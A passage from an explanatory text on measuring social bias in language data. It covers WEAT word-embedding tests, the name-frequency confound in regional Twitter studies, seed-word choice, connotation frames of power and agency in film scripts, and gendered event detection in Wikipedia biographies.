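The p-value is the share of splits that score at least as high as the real one. Four words allow only six splits, which in the example score 0.60, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.60. The real split has the highest score, 0.60, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with two career words and two family words, so this test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. (Caliskan and colleagues' formula counts only splits that score strictly higher than the real one, which would give a p-value of zero here, but their description in words includes ties.) *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns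 more generally that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 splits, enough for the p-value to fall well below 0.05.

As Caliskan and colleagues point out, the "subjects" of the test are words. Even a tiny p-value therefore doesn't show whether a new sample of text, or a different choice of words, would give the same result.

### Agreement with tests on people

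Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe embeddings that GloVe's developers had already trained on 840 billion words from Common Crawl. This public archive of web pages was also used to train later language models. GloVe's training had counted how often words appeared together within a ten-word window. The researchers looked for published association tests that had used word lists with human participants, and repeated eight of them on the embeddings.

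| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
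| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

All eight tests gave significant effects in the same direction as in people, which is impressive for a program that learned only from text. The effect sizes agree much less well. Male names and careers gave the weakest effect in people and the strongest in the embeddings. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, and the main finding is the agreement in direction.

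They also scored the names of 50 occupations and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of workers in those jobs who were women in the United States in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who are women was 0.84. Pilot work on a related task had given much weaker results with raw counts of co-occurring words. Compressing the counts into a few hundred numbers per word brings out patterns too faint to see in the counts themselves.

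Later work supports the link between embeddings and human attitudes but finds it stronger for some biases than others. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (2020) compared embeddings with surveys on seventeen dimensions of social meaning. The two matched closely on average, but much better for gender than for race, and only the most salient biases could be reliably inferred from the embeddings. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) combined embeddings with standard psychological data and predicted people's implicit attitudes better than self-reported attitudes do.

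### Anti-Black associations across US regions

If WEAT detects the attitudes of a whole society, it might also show where in a country prejudice is strongest. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested this on Twitter in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*. They took a random 10% of tweets from January 2010 to May 2014 and 1% for the rest of 2014. They assigned each tweet to a metropolitan area using its coordinates or, if it had none, the location in the user's profile. After removing retweets and dropping areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets, they had 1.12 billion tweets from 214 of the 384 US metropolitan areas.

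Because half a million tweets is not much text for learning embeddings from scratch, the researchers first trained one word2vec model on about a million tweets, drawn equally from every area. For each area, they then trained a copy of it further on 500,000 local tweets, so that it kept the common meanings and learned local usage. They repeated the whole process five times and averaged the scores. The tweets trained only these small models, and the study doesn't connect them with any chatbot.

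The word lists came from Caliskan and colleagues and consisted of names typical of Black and white Americans, along with pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score means that Black names lie closer to the unpleasant words than white names do.

The researchers compared each area's score with five other measures. Implicit bias was the average result of the Implicit Association Test on race for people in the area who took it on the Project Implicit website. Explicit bias was how much more warmly the same people said they felt towards white Americans than towards Black Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action were averages for white respondents to a national survey. Residential segregation was the proportion of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly mixed.

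The first row of results contains simple correlations. The other rows contain standardised regression coefficients, which have a similar scale, from models that control for other differences between areas. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
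| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Poverty, population, education and similar factors | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Whether tweets seem to reveal how biased a region is depends on the measure of bias. Tweets looked more biased in areas with more implicit bias, and this result holds up against a long list of standard controls. But the last three columns should have raised suspicion, because tweets looked *less* biased in areas with more racial resentment among white people, more segregation, or more opposition to affirmative action. The correlations are also weaker than the paper's word "strongly" suggests, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between areas. The two positive results,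 for implicit and explicit bias, are nearly the same result, because those measures had a correlation of 0.89.

The last row has the explanation. For each area, van Loon and colleagues counted how often the names on both lists occurred and calculated what proportion of those occurrences were Black names. Once they controlled for that proportion, none of the five relationships was significant.

They trace the problem to two facts. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, whatever the words mean. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words. Black names are rare on Twitter wherever few Black Americans live, so those areas get high anti-Black scores even if nobody there tweets anything hostile. A city where people write warmly about the few Black people they mention could score worse than one where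 abuse is common.

This would also explain the signs in the table, although van Loon and colleagues don't say so. The website averages include people of every race. An area with few Black residents has few Black test-takers, which probably raises its average bias. The survey averages include only white people, so they have no such link to the area's racial mix. If the WEAT score mostly measures how few Black people live in an area, it could easily correlate positively with the website averages and negatively with the survey averages.

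In the preprint by van Loon and colleagues, the share of Black residents and the share of Black names had over half their variance in common. Controlling for the share of Black residents removed part of the effect, but implicit and explicit bias stayed significant until the researchers controlled for the share of Black names.

The case is less complete than the paper suggests, though. For implicit bias, the coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.06, which is convincing. For segregation, it is −0.12 with any of the three sets of controls, and only its significance changes, which is weak evidence that name frequency explains the relationship. Still, a negative relationship with segregation counts against WEAT as a measure of prejudice.

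The finding matters less to someone studying the embeddings themselves. A CV filter built on them might rate Black applicants lower because their names are rare, and this would still harm those applicants. But researchers who use WEAT to study what people wrote can't treat the score as a fact about the writing until they have ruled out word frequency as the cause. Embedding scores are also a poor guide to how finished systems behave. The preprint cites a 2020 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that found no meaningful correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in applications that used them.

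It's unclear how much name frequency affects the original result for names on the web. Caliskan and colleagues left out some African American names because they were too rare in Common Crawl, and deleted the same number of European American names at random to keep the lists equal in length. The names on the two lists could still differ greatly in frequency, and van Loon and colleagues did not repeat the web test with a control for this.

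### Bias scores from shuffled text

Twitter users in different cities differ in many ways, so a regional study can't fully isolate the effect of frequency. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, isolated it by putting all the words of the 2021 English Wikipedia in random order. Each word remained as common as before, but its neighbours were now random, so no pair of words should have been more alike than any other.

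Common words came out similar to each other in all three kinds of embeddings trained on the scrambled Wikipedia text. The pattern held across four more random shuffles and 78 combinations of training settings, including different window sizes. The similarity can't have come from the meaning of the Wikipedia text, because scrambling had removed it.

A second experiment showed how this can affect a bias score. In the original Wikipedia, "he" occurs about 12 million times and "she" about 3.5 million times. The researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000. Random deletion makes "he" rarer without changing the kinds of sentences it occurs in. They then measured, for each of more than 4,000 other words, whether it lay closer to "she" or to "he".

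With GloVe, the scores changed enough to reverse words' gender associations. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". With FastText, another embedding program, every word looked female on average. The same thing happened in comparisons of "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

The most extreme version is unrealistic because "she" was then over 300 times as common as "he". But minority names can easily be many times rarer than majority names, and researchers who compare decades or countries often use corpora in which the groups' frequencies differ. Odds ratios and PMI scores largely avoid the problem because they divide by how often each group appears.

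### Choosing the words

Every WEAT result depends on the words, called seeds, in its four lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias and found some odd choices. A list of unpleasant words included "divorce", "jail" and "poverty", one for domestic work included "mom", and one for ugliness included "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled". Antoniak and Mimno warn that collecting seeds from crowd workers can build popular stereotypes into the measure in this way. A list of Black surnames and a list of white surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the scale built from them barely separated the two lists.

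Antoniak and Mimno then tested how much the choice of word list matters. They trained embeddings on Goodreads book reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. One list consisted of words such as "woman", "girl" and "sister". Another contained "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", so a test using it would partly measure reviewers' attitudes toward particular roles, such as nannies.

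Seven of the 18 papers took seeds from earlier work on bias. Reusing seeds makes studies easier to compare, but a word may be common in one corpus and rare in another, or mean something else there. WEAT's names for Black and white Americans are an example. *Anchoring race* (2026) found that names from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe gave more stable measures of race than other sets, and that American names worked less well outside their original setting.

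An ordinary embedding also mixes a word's different meanings. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, use the example of "black", which can describe a dress or a person. When they gave each meaning its own embedding, they found biases in cases where the ordinary embedding had shown none.

Frame analysis also needs word lists for the groups, and a list that includes "nanny" will skew its counts. But the skew is easier to find than in an embedding test, because an analyst can remove "nanny" and count again in seconds, or read the sentences it added to the count.

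### The group that nobody mentions

WEAT assumes that its two groups are symmetric, but writers often treat one group as the default and label only the other. A newspaper may call one politician "a Black senator" and his white colleague just "a senator". The embeddings then capture much less about the word "white" than about the word "Black", because white senators mostly appear in the text without a racial label.

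*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) tested whether everyday words lean towards the default group. The study drew a line from African names to European names in three sets of embeddings and placed 180 supposedly neutral words, such as the names of tools, along it. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia and news, at least 99% of these words fell on the European side. The lean was much smaller in embeddings trained on Google News and on South African news. Word frequency explained less than 17% of the variation. Five raters had checked the words for neutrality, but they agreed barely more than chance would predict, so some of the words may not have been neutral.

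*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* found the same pattern for gender. In three studies and three replications, the word "person" was closer to words for men than to words for women.

How much this distorts WEAT results depends on the comparison. If every word's score is shifted 0.3 towards the European names, the shift cancels out, because WEAT subtracts one target list's score from the other's. It doesn't cancel when a researcher reports the score of a single word and treats zero as neutral. "Hammer" would then appear to be associated with white people, and a word that white and Black Americans use equally would look biased. The shift also doesn't cancel if it differs from word to word, for example because it is larger for common words.

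### Whether readers notice the same associations

As with frame counts, a correlation with outside figures doesn't show whether readers would get the same impression from the texts. Researchers had mostly not studied this question because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of articles and report their impressions.

Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, avoided this problem. They used an earlier study of 697,913 German news articles, which had used GloVe to measure whether ethnic groups were closer to words of fear or words of admiration. Italians were about equally close to both. The researchers picked pairs of sentences from the articles, each pair linking Italians indirectly to one of the two emotions. In one pair, a sentence mentions an Italian actor who rarely discusses his family, and a sentence from elsewhere praises an actor's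 admirable performance. Neither sentence calls an Italian admirable, but the word "actor" connects the two.

The researchers then deleted all other mentions of Italians from the corpus, inserted only the fear sentences, the admiration sentences or the neutral ones, and trained new embeddings a hundred times on each version. The scores moved as expected. The fear sentences gave a clear result, while the scores for the admiration sentences overlapped somewhat with those for the neutral ones.

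Next, 1,937 volunteers each read 50 sentences from one of the three sets and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. The set they read accounted for 20% of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. The researchers had designed the study to detect an effect of 2%. The only prediction that failed was that the admiring sentences would make Italians seem less frightening than the neutral ones did.

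This is the best evidence that embedding scores are related to how people read texts. It covers one group, one pair of emotions and sentences that the researchers chose for their strong associations. The articles didn't contain enough frightening sentences about Italians, so the researchers had to take sentences about Spaniards and change the nationality. Of the participants, 83.5% had the Abitur, the highest German school qualification. Müller and colleagues note that Italian immigrants might read the same sentences differently.

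The readers may also have reacted to plainly negative content rather than to indirect associations. In one of the fear sentences, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, and a reader can tell that this is negative without seeing a second article about escalating violence. The experiment shows that readers' judgments match the embeddings on which set is the fearful one, but not that readers pick up the faint, scattered associations that make embeddings distinctive.

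### What each method misses

Embeddings are weakest where frame analysis is strongest. Take two invented corpora. One repeats the sentence "The man killed the woman" a thousand times, and the other repeats "The woman killed the man" as often:

| Invented counts | "The man killed the woman" | "The woman killed the man" |
|---|---|---|
| "man" near "killed" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "woman" near "killed" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
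| Man as Killer | 1,000 | 0 |
| Woman as Killer | 0 | 1,000 |

An embedding program that ignores word order and distance uses only the information in the top two rows, so it cannot distinguish the two corpora. The invented counts for the Killing frame had the same limitation until they were separated by role.

In practice the problem is less severe. GloVe counts a neighbour one word away twice as much as one two words away, and in these sentences the killer is mentioned next to the verb and the victim two words from it. More importantly, in real text killers are mentioned near words like "arrested" and "trial", and victims near words like "funeral". If the killers in a corpus are usually men, the vector for "man" will move towards the one for "arrested". But it will also move that way if men are often witnesses or police officers, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

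Embeddings are better than frame analysis at capturing bias in descriptions that involve no event. A corpus might repeatedly call women "hysterical" and men "brilliant" without describing any action. FrameNet has frames for many adjectives, but a study that counts who kills, hires or marries whom will miss these descriptions. Embeddings use every word within the context window, including words not yet in FrameNet.

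Word embeddings can also link associations that appear in different texts, as with the Italian actor. Frame analysis works one sentence at a time, so it would label the actor in one article and the admirable performance in another without connecting Italians with admiration. If a language model learns stereotypes partly through such indirect links, frame counts will underestimate what it could learn.

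The drawback is that, as Müller and colleagues stress, a score belongs to the whole corpus and can't be broken down by sentence. They therefore had to reconstruct the likely sentences and retrain the embeddings hundreds of times, and the main analysis took seven days. In frame analysis, an analyst who finds an odd ratio in the Killing frame can read the list of sentences behind it. With such a list, someone might have noticed the problem in the Twitter study much sooner, because a reader looking for hostile sentences behind the high scores wouldn't have found enough of them.

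### Frames and embeddings on the same task

Direct comparisons of the two methods are rare. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *ReFRAME or Remain*, entered a frame-based method in an existing competition for programs that detect changes in word meaning. The English part has 37 words and two collections of text, one from 1810 to 1860 and one from 1960 to 2010. Annotators had judged how much each word's meaning had changed, and the programs had to rank the words in the same order.

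Phan-Tat and colleagues ran Chanin's parser on about 49,000 sentences and recorded every frame that each word evoked or filled a role in. They then compared each word's mix of frames in the two periods, using a measure that runs from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no frames in common). For example, as "plane" came to mean an aircraft, it appeared more often in frames about selling, departing and moving. It appeared less often in frames about identity and about parts and wholes, which Phan-Tat and colleagues link to its older, dimensional meaning.

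The frame method's ranking had a correlation of 0.306 with the human ranking. This placed it ninth among nearly thirty systems and baselines, ahead of many that used embeddings, including some that compute a new embedding for each sentence. The best system, which uses embeddings, reached 0.757. With only 37 words, a correlation of 0.306 is not quite significant at the usual 5% level, so the frame method's exact place among the systems means little. When the task was only to decide whether a word had changed, the frame method was right for 23 of the 37 words.

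None of this measures bias, because the competition involves no social groups. A program could reliably detect that "plane" has changed its meaning and still fail to detect how a newspaper portrays women. An analyst could, however, use the same technique to compare the mix of frames for women with the mix for men. Because the measure splits into a contribution from each frame, the result would show which situations account for the difference.

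The competition also covers German, Latin and Swedish, but Phan-Tat and colleagues had to leave those out. An embedding program needs only text, while frame analysis needs a parser, and they found none for Latin. They tried a Swedish parser on 30 simple sentences, and 13 of the labels looked doubtful. It put "Jag såg en film igår" ("I saw a film yesterday") in the Cutting frame, presumably because "såg" is also the Swedish noun for a saw.

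## Film scripts: power and agency in verbs

A frame label gives each participant a role, but it doesn't record how the verb makes that person look. "He demanded mercy from the court" and "he implored the court for mercy" describe the same request, but only "demanded" suggests he has authority over the court. Connotation frames record these implications for individual verbs. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues introduced them in 2016, and *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) extended them to power and agency.

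Power is the authority of a verb's subject relative to its object. In "X vetoes Y", X outranks Y. In "X idolizes Y", Y has more authority, and in "X marries Y" the two are about equal. Agency concerns only the subject. It is how decisive the verb makes them seem and how far they push their own story forward. "Determine" implies more agency than "experience", and "assess" more than "accept". The grammatical agent of a verb can have low agency, as the princess does in "The princess waited for her prince".

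Three crowd workers labelled each of about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. They read sentences with placeholders, such as "X rescued Y", and chose whether X had more authority, Y had more, or the two were similar. If they had read "He rescued her", their ideas about men and women might have affected their answers, and the lexicon would have contained some of the bias it was meant to detect.

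The workers often disagreed about whether a verb was neutral, but they rarely gave opposite answers. Pairs of workers chose the same label 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. Sap and colleagues also report agreement of 96% for power and 94% for agency when a middle answer counts as agreeing with either extreme.

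Most of the labels also favor the subject, with about 73% of the verbs giving it more power than the object and 78% giving it high agency. A character therefore usually looks powerful just by being the subject of a verb, and the score is similar to a simple count of who acts. The lexicon adds information to that count mainly through the minority of verbs with other labels, such as "obey", "wait" and "implore".

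### From verbs to characters

Sap and colleagues applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts. A program found about 21,000 characters and assigned each a gender from first names and from words such as "duchess" in the first three passages describing the character. Women made up 34.6% of them. A parser then searched the scripts' narration, which describes what characters do, for the verbs that had each character as subject.

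The paper annotates a scene from *Sherlock Holmes* (2009) that shows how the labels combine. One man beckons Irene forward, and another traps her and closes in to grab her. She hits him, slices through his clothes with a knife, signals him to be quiet, frisks him and mugs him. Two of the verbs with Irene as their subject give her more power (frisk and mug), and one is neutral (signal). "Slice" gives her high agency but has no power label here.

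The film study used only the verbs of which a character is the subject, so Irene does well. Later software also scores objects, adding 1 for the more powerful participant and subtracting 1 for the less powerful. Irene is the object of "beckon", "trap" and "grab", which changes the result:

Irene's average power = (1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 6 = −0.17

Most readers would say that Irene wins this scene easily. The average doesn't account for the order of events, and the grab lowers her score even though the man takes three blows to the chin while attempting it.

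Sap and colleagues used logistic regression to test how well each measure predicts a character's gender. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. For example, an odds ratio of 0.39 for high-agency verbs means that each standard deviation increase in that measure multiplies the odds that the character is a woman by 0.39.

| Verbs | Narration | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| High agency | 0.39 | 0.11 |
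| Low agency | 1.32 | 2.63 |
| Subject has more power | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Object has more power | not significant | 1.27 |

The dialogue column covers the verbs that characters speak, regardless of whom the verbs describe. Male characters also gave more orders than female characters and hedged less.

These results account for the number of words each character has and hold after controls for genre and individual films, so the skew isn't just a matter of women appearing in romances and men in war films. Its size is harder to judge because the paper gives no average scores for women and men. Longer parts contain more verbs of every kind, so characters with the same number of words may rarely differ in score by a whole standard deviation, and the ratios could make the gap look bigger than a viewer would find it.

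Sap and colleagues suggest that screenwriters use women more for a film's look than for its plot. The verbs are consistent with this claim but don't show that it's true, since a character can change the plot by waiting or accepting. The study also doesn't link the scripts to any language model.

### The comparison with the Bechdel test

A film passes the Bechdel test if it has two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man. Sap and colleagues found ratings for 324 of the films they studied in an online database, and about 42% of those failed.

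Films in which women spoke more were more likely to pass the Bechdel test, but films in which women's dialogue had more high-agency verbs were much more likely to fail. Sap and colleagues speculate that such films show women mainly in male-dominated settings. The result may instead be a statistical artifact. Women who speak more also use more verbs, and when two measures rise together, a regression can give them large coefficients with opposite signs that mean little separately. The coefficients here, 10.02 for the amount women say and −9.65 for their high-agency verbs, look a lot like that pattern.

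The individual films are more convincing. *Sherlock Holmes* fails the Bechdel test even though one of its characters, Irene, is armed with a knife. *Frozen* passes, but in its Wikipedia plot summary Elsa is the only woman whose verbs give her both high power and high agency, and her sister Anna, also a protagonist, scores much lower. A film can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other, because the Bechdel test checks whether women are present and talk to each other, while the lexicon describes what they do.

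### Sentences that the lexicon gets wrong

The lexicon has one power label and one agency label per verb, whatever the rest of the sentence says. These invented sentences each cause a different problem:

| Sentence | What the verb's label implies | What the sentence means |
|---|---|---|
| She did not obey the guard. | She is passive. | She defied him. |
| The mayor grandly vetoed the rain and got soaked. | The mayor has authority. | The mayor is ridiculous. |
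| The bailiff served the tenant with an eviction notice. | The same as for a waiter who serves a customer. | The bailiff has legal power over the tenant. |
| The general saluted the private. | The private has more authority. | The general outranks the private. |

Reversing a verb's label when the verb is negated doesn't always work. "She did not obey" suggests defiance, but "She did not dominate the meeting" doesn't imply that she was submissive. An analyst can drop negated verbs instead, which avoids wrong labels but also discards evidence of defiance like that in the first example.

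Irony is much harder to detect, because nothing in the grammar marks it. Film characters are often sarcastic, so the dialogue results deserve more caution than the narration results.

A frame-semantic parser could distinguish the senses of "serve", so that people could label each sense instead of the verb. That would take more labelling, and the parser's mistakes would affect the scores.

The placeholders keep gender stereotypes out of the labels by hiding who acts, but they also hide rank, which often decides who has power, as with the general's salute. Readers may also judge the same verb differently depending on the gender of the person acting. If they find a woman who "demands" something less authoritative than a man who does, the lexicon will not capture that difference, even though it is the kind of bias the study is about.

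Like parser errors, these mistakes do the most damage when they affect one group more than the other. If scripts often describe women as refusing to obey and men as obeying, the lexicon will make the women look as passive as the men.

### Riveter and stories by language models

*Riveter* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) presented a free program of the same name that made the lexicon much easier to use. The program links pronouns to the people they refer to, finds each verb's subject and object, looks up the verb in the lexicon and averages the scores for each person. It matches verbs by their dictionary form, so "obeyed" counts as "obey". The paper describes no step for negation, so "did not obey" would also count as "obey".

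One test of the power scores used 85 stories that GPT-3.5 wrote about pairs of characters with unequal power. The more powerful characters had an average score of 0.265, and the less powerful ones 0.0364. This shows that the scores can reflect an obvious difference in status, but differences between women and men in ordinary text are usually subtler.

Later studies that use Riveter on very different material include *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (2025). The largest recent example, *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026), is about nations. It scored Wikipedia articles in 20 languages on 158 wars, after translating them all into English. The English, Hebrew, Japanese and Russian editions gave their own side more agency than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave it less. Editions also tended to give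 their own side less power in battles that it had lost, so the scores partly reflect what happened in the battles.

Studies of stories by language models often report "power" or "agency" without using the verb lexicon. For example, Li Lucy and David Bamman used word embeddings to compare words about characters in GPT-3's stories with lists of strong and weak words, as *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) describes. Their finding that GPT-3 associated male characters with power therefore comes from a different method, which has the weaknesses of word embeddings.

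The newest studies use several more:

| Study | Text | How it measures agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) | Messages by three language models for different audiences | Counts high- and low-agency verbs | The difference between messages for men and women was inconsistent across models |
| Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias* | Short stories by GPT-4 | Counts grammatical agents | In private settings such as homes, men scored 0.81 and women 0.51 |
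| Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias* | 62,873 bedtime stories by 16 language models | Counts words from a dictionary of agency | Agency words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters |

The results aren't comparable, because a verb such as "obey" makes someone an agent in the second study but would lower their agency in a study that uses the verb lexicon. The bedtime story results also don't show how the models portray boys and girls, because the prompts specified the listening child's gender and the dictionary counts included words about every character.

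*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) replaces word lists with a classifier that labels whole sentences as agentic (independent or focused on achievement) or communal (warm or cooperative). It correctly labeled 91.69% of test sentences from biographies. Because the classifier reads the whole sentence, it could learn that "did not obey" differs from "obeyed", but overall accuracy doesn't show whether it has.

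None of these measures helps much when a group is nearly absent. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue 23,800 stories about talking animals whose gender the prompt left open. The animal was male in 40.6% of the stories and female in only 2.2%, or about 520 stories. More than half of the female animals were cats, so an average power score for the female characters would mostly describe cats.

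### Checks with human readers

Sap and colleagues asked people about single verbs but had no one rate a whole scene or character. Instead, they relied on their results agreeing with earlier research on hedging, commands and pronouns.

Xia and Gomez-Zara also asked people to judge verbs in context. For each of four languages, they showed annotators 50 combinations of subject, verb and object, each in its original sentence with two sentences before it and two after. In English, the annotators' combined judgement matched the lexicon for 68% of the combinations on power and 64% on agency. Agreement was somewhat higher in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, but the differences between languages weren't significant.

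Some of the mismatches occurred because the software picked the wrong subject in four of the 50 English cases. Leaving those out raises the match on power to 74%. But if about 73% of the verbs in these articles give the subject more power, as in the lexicon, always answering "the subject" would do about as well.

The bedtime stories provide the best check on whole stories. Three people read 50 pairs of stories, each with one for a daughter and one for a son. The same model wrote both stories in a pair, from prompts with the same kind of narrator and the same country. The readers rated which story emphasised agency, warmth and other qualities more. Their ratings agreed well, with alphas between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, warmth, ability and family, far above the 0.27 for the agency of single verbs. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people seem to find agency easier to recognise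 in a story than in "X accepts Y".

Muthukumarana and colleagues compared the ratings with the dictionary counts. The correlation was 0.67 for warmth. For agency it was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. The count that showed 8.5% more agency in stories for sons may therefore be a poor measure of how much agency readers see in them.

This result doesn't directly test the film lexicon, which scores verbs and assigns them to particular characters. Scoring each character separately might work better, since a dragon's conquests would no longer make the hero look active. But the result does show that a word count can produce a clear and consistent gender difference across thousands of stories while matching readers' impressions poorly. Researchers could easily run the same comparison on film scenes by having people rate the characters and checking those ratings against the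 verb scores.

A language model wouldn't yet be a reliable substitute for human raters. When Muthukumarana and colleagues gave a recent OpenAI model the same 50 pairs and criteria, its agreement with the human ratings was between 0.18 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

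## Wikipedia biographies: events in the lives of women and men

Wikipedia, unlike the film scripts, is documented as training data for language models. Google trained BERT (2018) on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training text but included them in GPT-3's (2020), where they made up about 3% of the mix. The Pile, a public corpus from the research group EleutherAI, contains English Wikipedia, and Meta's first LLaMA model (2023) was trained on Wikipedia in 20 languages. Stranisci, Lai and colleagues note in *WikiBias* that developers have also used Wikipedia to filter poor-quality documents out of pretraining corpora, so it can affect which other pages a model learns from.

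Biographies are a large part of Wikipedia. In *Developing a Multilingual Corpus of Wikipedia Biographies*, Devinney, Eklund and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 1.2 million from the English edition. They sorted the vocabulary of 50,000 of these into 50 topics, groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. Words such as "she" and "her" were prominent in only one topic, family and relationships, while "he" and "his" were prominent in politics, war and many others. Topics don't show what women do in the articles, but two studies of events come closer. Neither study checked whether a particular model was trained on its articles, though the corpora above probably contain versions of many of them.

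### Events without roles

Event detection is part of what a frame parser does. An event detector finds the words that evoke situations, and some detectors also label the type of situation. In "Ana married Luis and moved to Lima", a detector marks "married" and "moved". A frame parser would also choose a specific frame for each word and label Ana and Luis as the partners.

Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, collected Wikipedia articles about 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations and compared their "Career" and "Personal Life" sections. Only 4,425 had a Career section and 3,429 had a Personal Life section. Some comparisons were small because each used equal numbers of women and men from one occupation, and only 30 male artists and 39 female musicians had a Career section.

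Their detector, trained on news articles, marks only the word that evokes the event. They chose it because such detectors cover more kinds of events than programs that also look for participants. A second program, EventPlus, then assigned each event a type, such as Life, Conflict or Justice. These types are much coarser than frames. For example, birth and marriage both count as Life.

For each occupation and section, Sun and Peng ranked the events by odds ratio, dividing an event's odds in men's articles by its odds in women's. Events with the highest ratios are the most typical of men's articles, and those with the lowest are the most typical of women's.

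The detector doesn't identify roles, which is a weakness here. If it finds "divorce" in an actress's Career section, the divorce could be hers, her parents' or her character's.

### Checking the detector for gender bias

If an event detector missed more marriages in men's articles than in women's, it would overstate how common marriage is in women's articles relative to men's. To check for such errors, two volunteers marked the events in 10,508 sentences from Career sections, and Sun and Peng compared the detector's output with these annotations. Recall was 87.1% for women and 89.8% for men, and precision was 95.3% for women and 93.4% for men.

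The overall gap in recall matters less than errors that affect a particular event more for one gender. The odds ratio compares each event with all the other events for the same gender, so missing the same share of every kind of event in women's articles would not change it.

Sun and Peng looked for such errors among the 50 most skewed events in each direction. For each event, they collected every sentence where the detector had found it, discarded the false detections by hand, and used the remaining sentences as templates. They replaced the celebrity's name in each template with 50 female and 50 male names, changed the pronouns and titles to match, and ran the detector on all 100 versions. If a template contained no first name, they changed only the pronouns and titles. For example, a sentence about Indrani Rahman, who "became the first Miss India" although she was married and had a child,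 became one about a man who was the first Mr India.

Every version still contains the event, so the share that the detector finds is its recall for that event and gender. Dividing the original count by this recall gives an estimate of the true count. In an invented example, the detector finds "married" 180 times for women with a recall of 0.90, and 80 times for men with a recall of 0.80:

Estimated count for women = 180 / 0.90 = 200

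Estimated count for men = 80 / 0.80 = 100

The correction reduces the ratio of the two counts from 2.25 to 2. (The formula printed in the paper divides by precision, but this is probably a slip, since the text and the appendix both describe recall.)

The detector performed about equally well on the female and male versions for most events. Sun and Peng corrected only events whose recall differed by more than 0.05. That threshold is harmless when recall is high, but if the detector finds 20% of the female versions and 16% of the male ones, the uncorrected ratio is off by a quarter. Some events did have very low recall on the altered sentences, even though the detector had found them in the originals.

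This is a good test of whether names and pronouns affect the detector, but it can't test much else, because all the templates come from sentences the detector had already labelled correctly. If editors tend to describe women's marriages in words the detector misses, no template will contain those words. The correction also leaves false detections in the original counts.

Some of the altered sentences are odd as well. One template says that Carole Baskin "married her second husband and joined his real estate business". Under the rules Sun and Peng describe, the male version has a man marrying *his* second husband. If a detector did worse on this version, the cause might be the less familiar kind of marriage rather than the subject's gender.

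### Weddings in career sections

The table lists the five most skewed events in each direction in the Career sections. The last two columns contain WEAT scores for the events and for the raw text.

| Occupation | Most typical of women | Most typical of men | Events | Raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | divorce, marriage, involve, organize, wedding | argue, election, protest, rise, shoot | 1.51 | −0.17 |
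| Actors | divorce, wedding, guest, name, commit | support, arrest, war, sue, trial | 0.88 | −0.19 |
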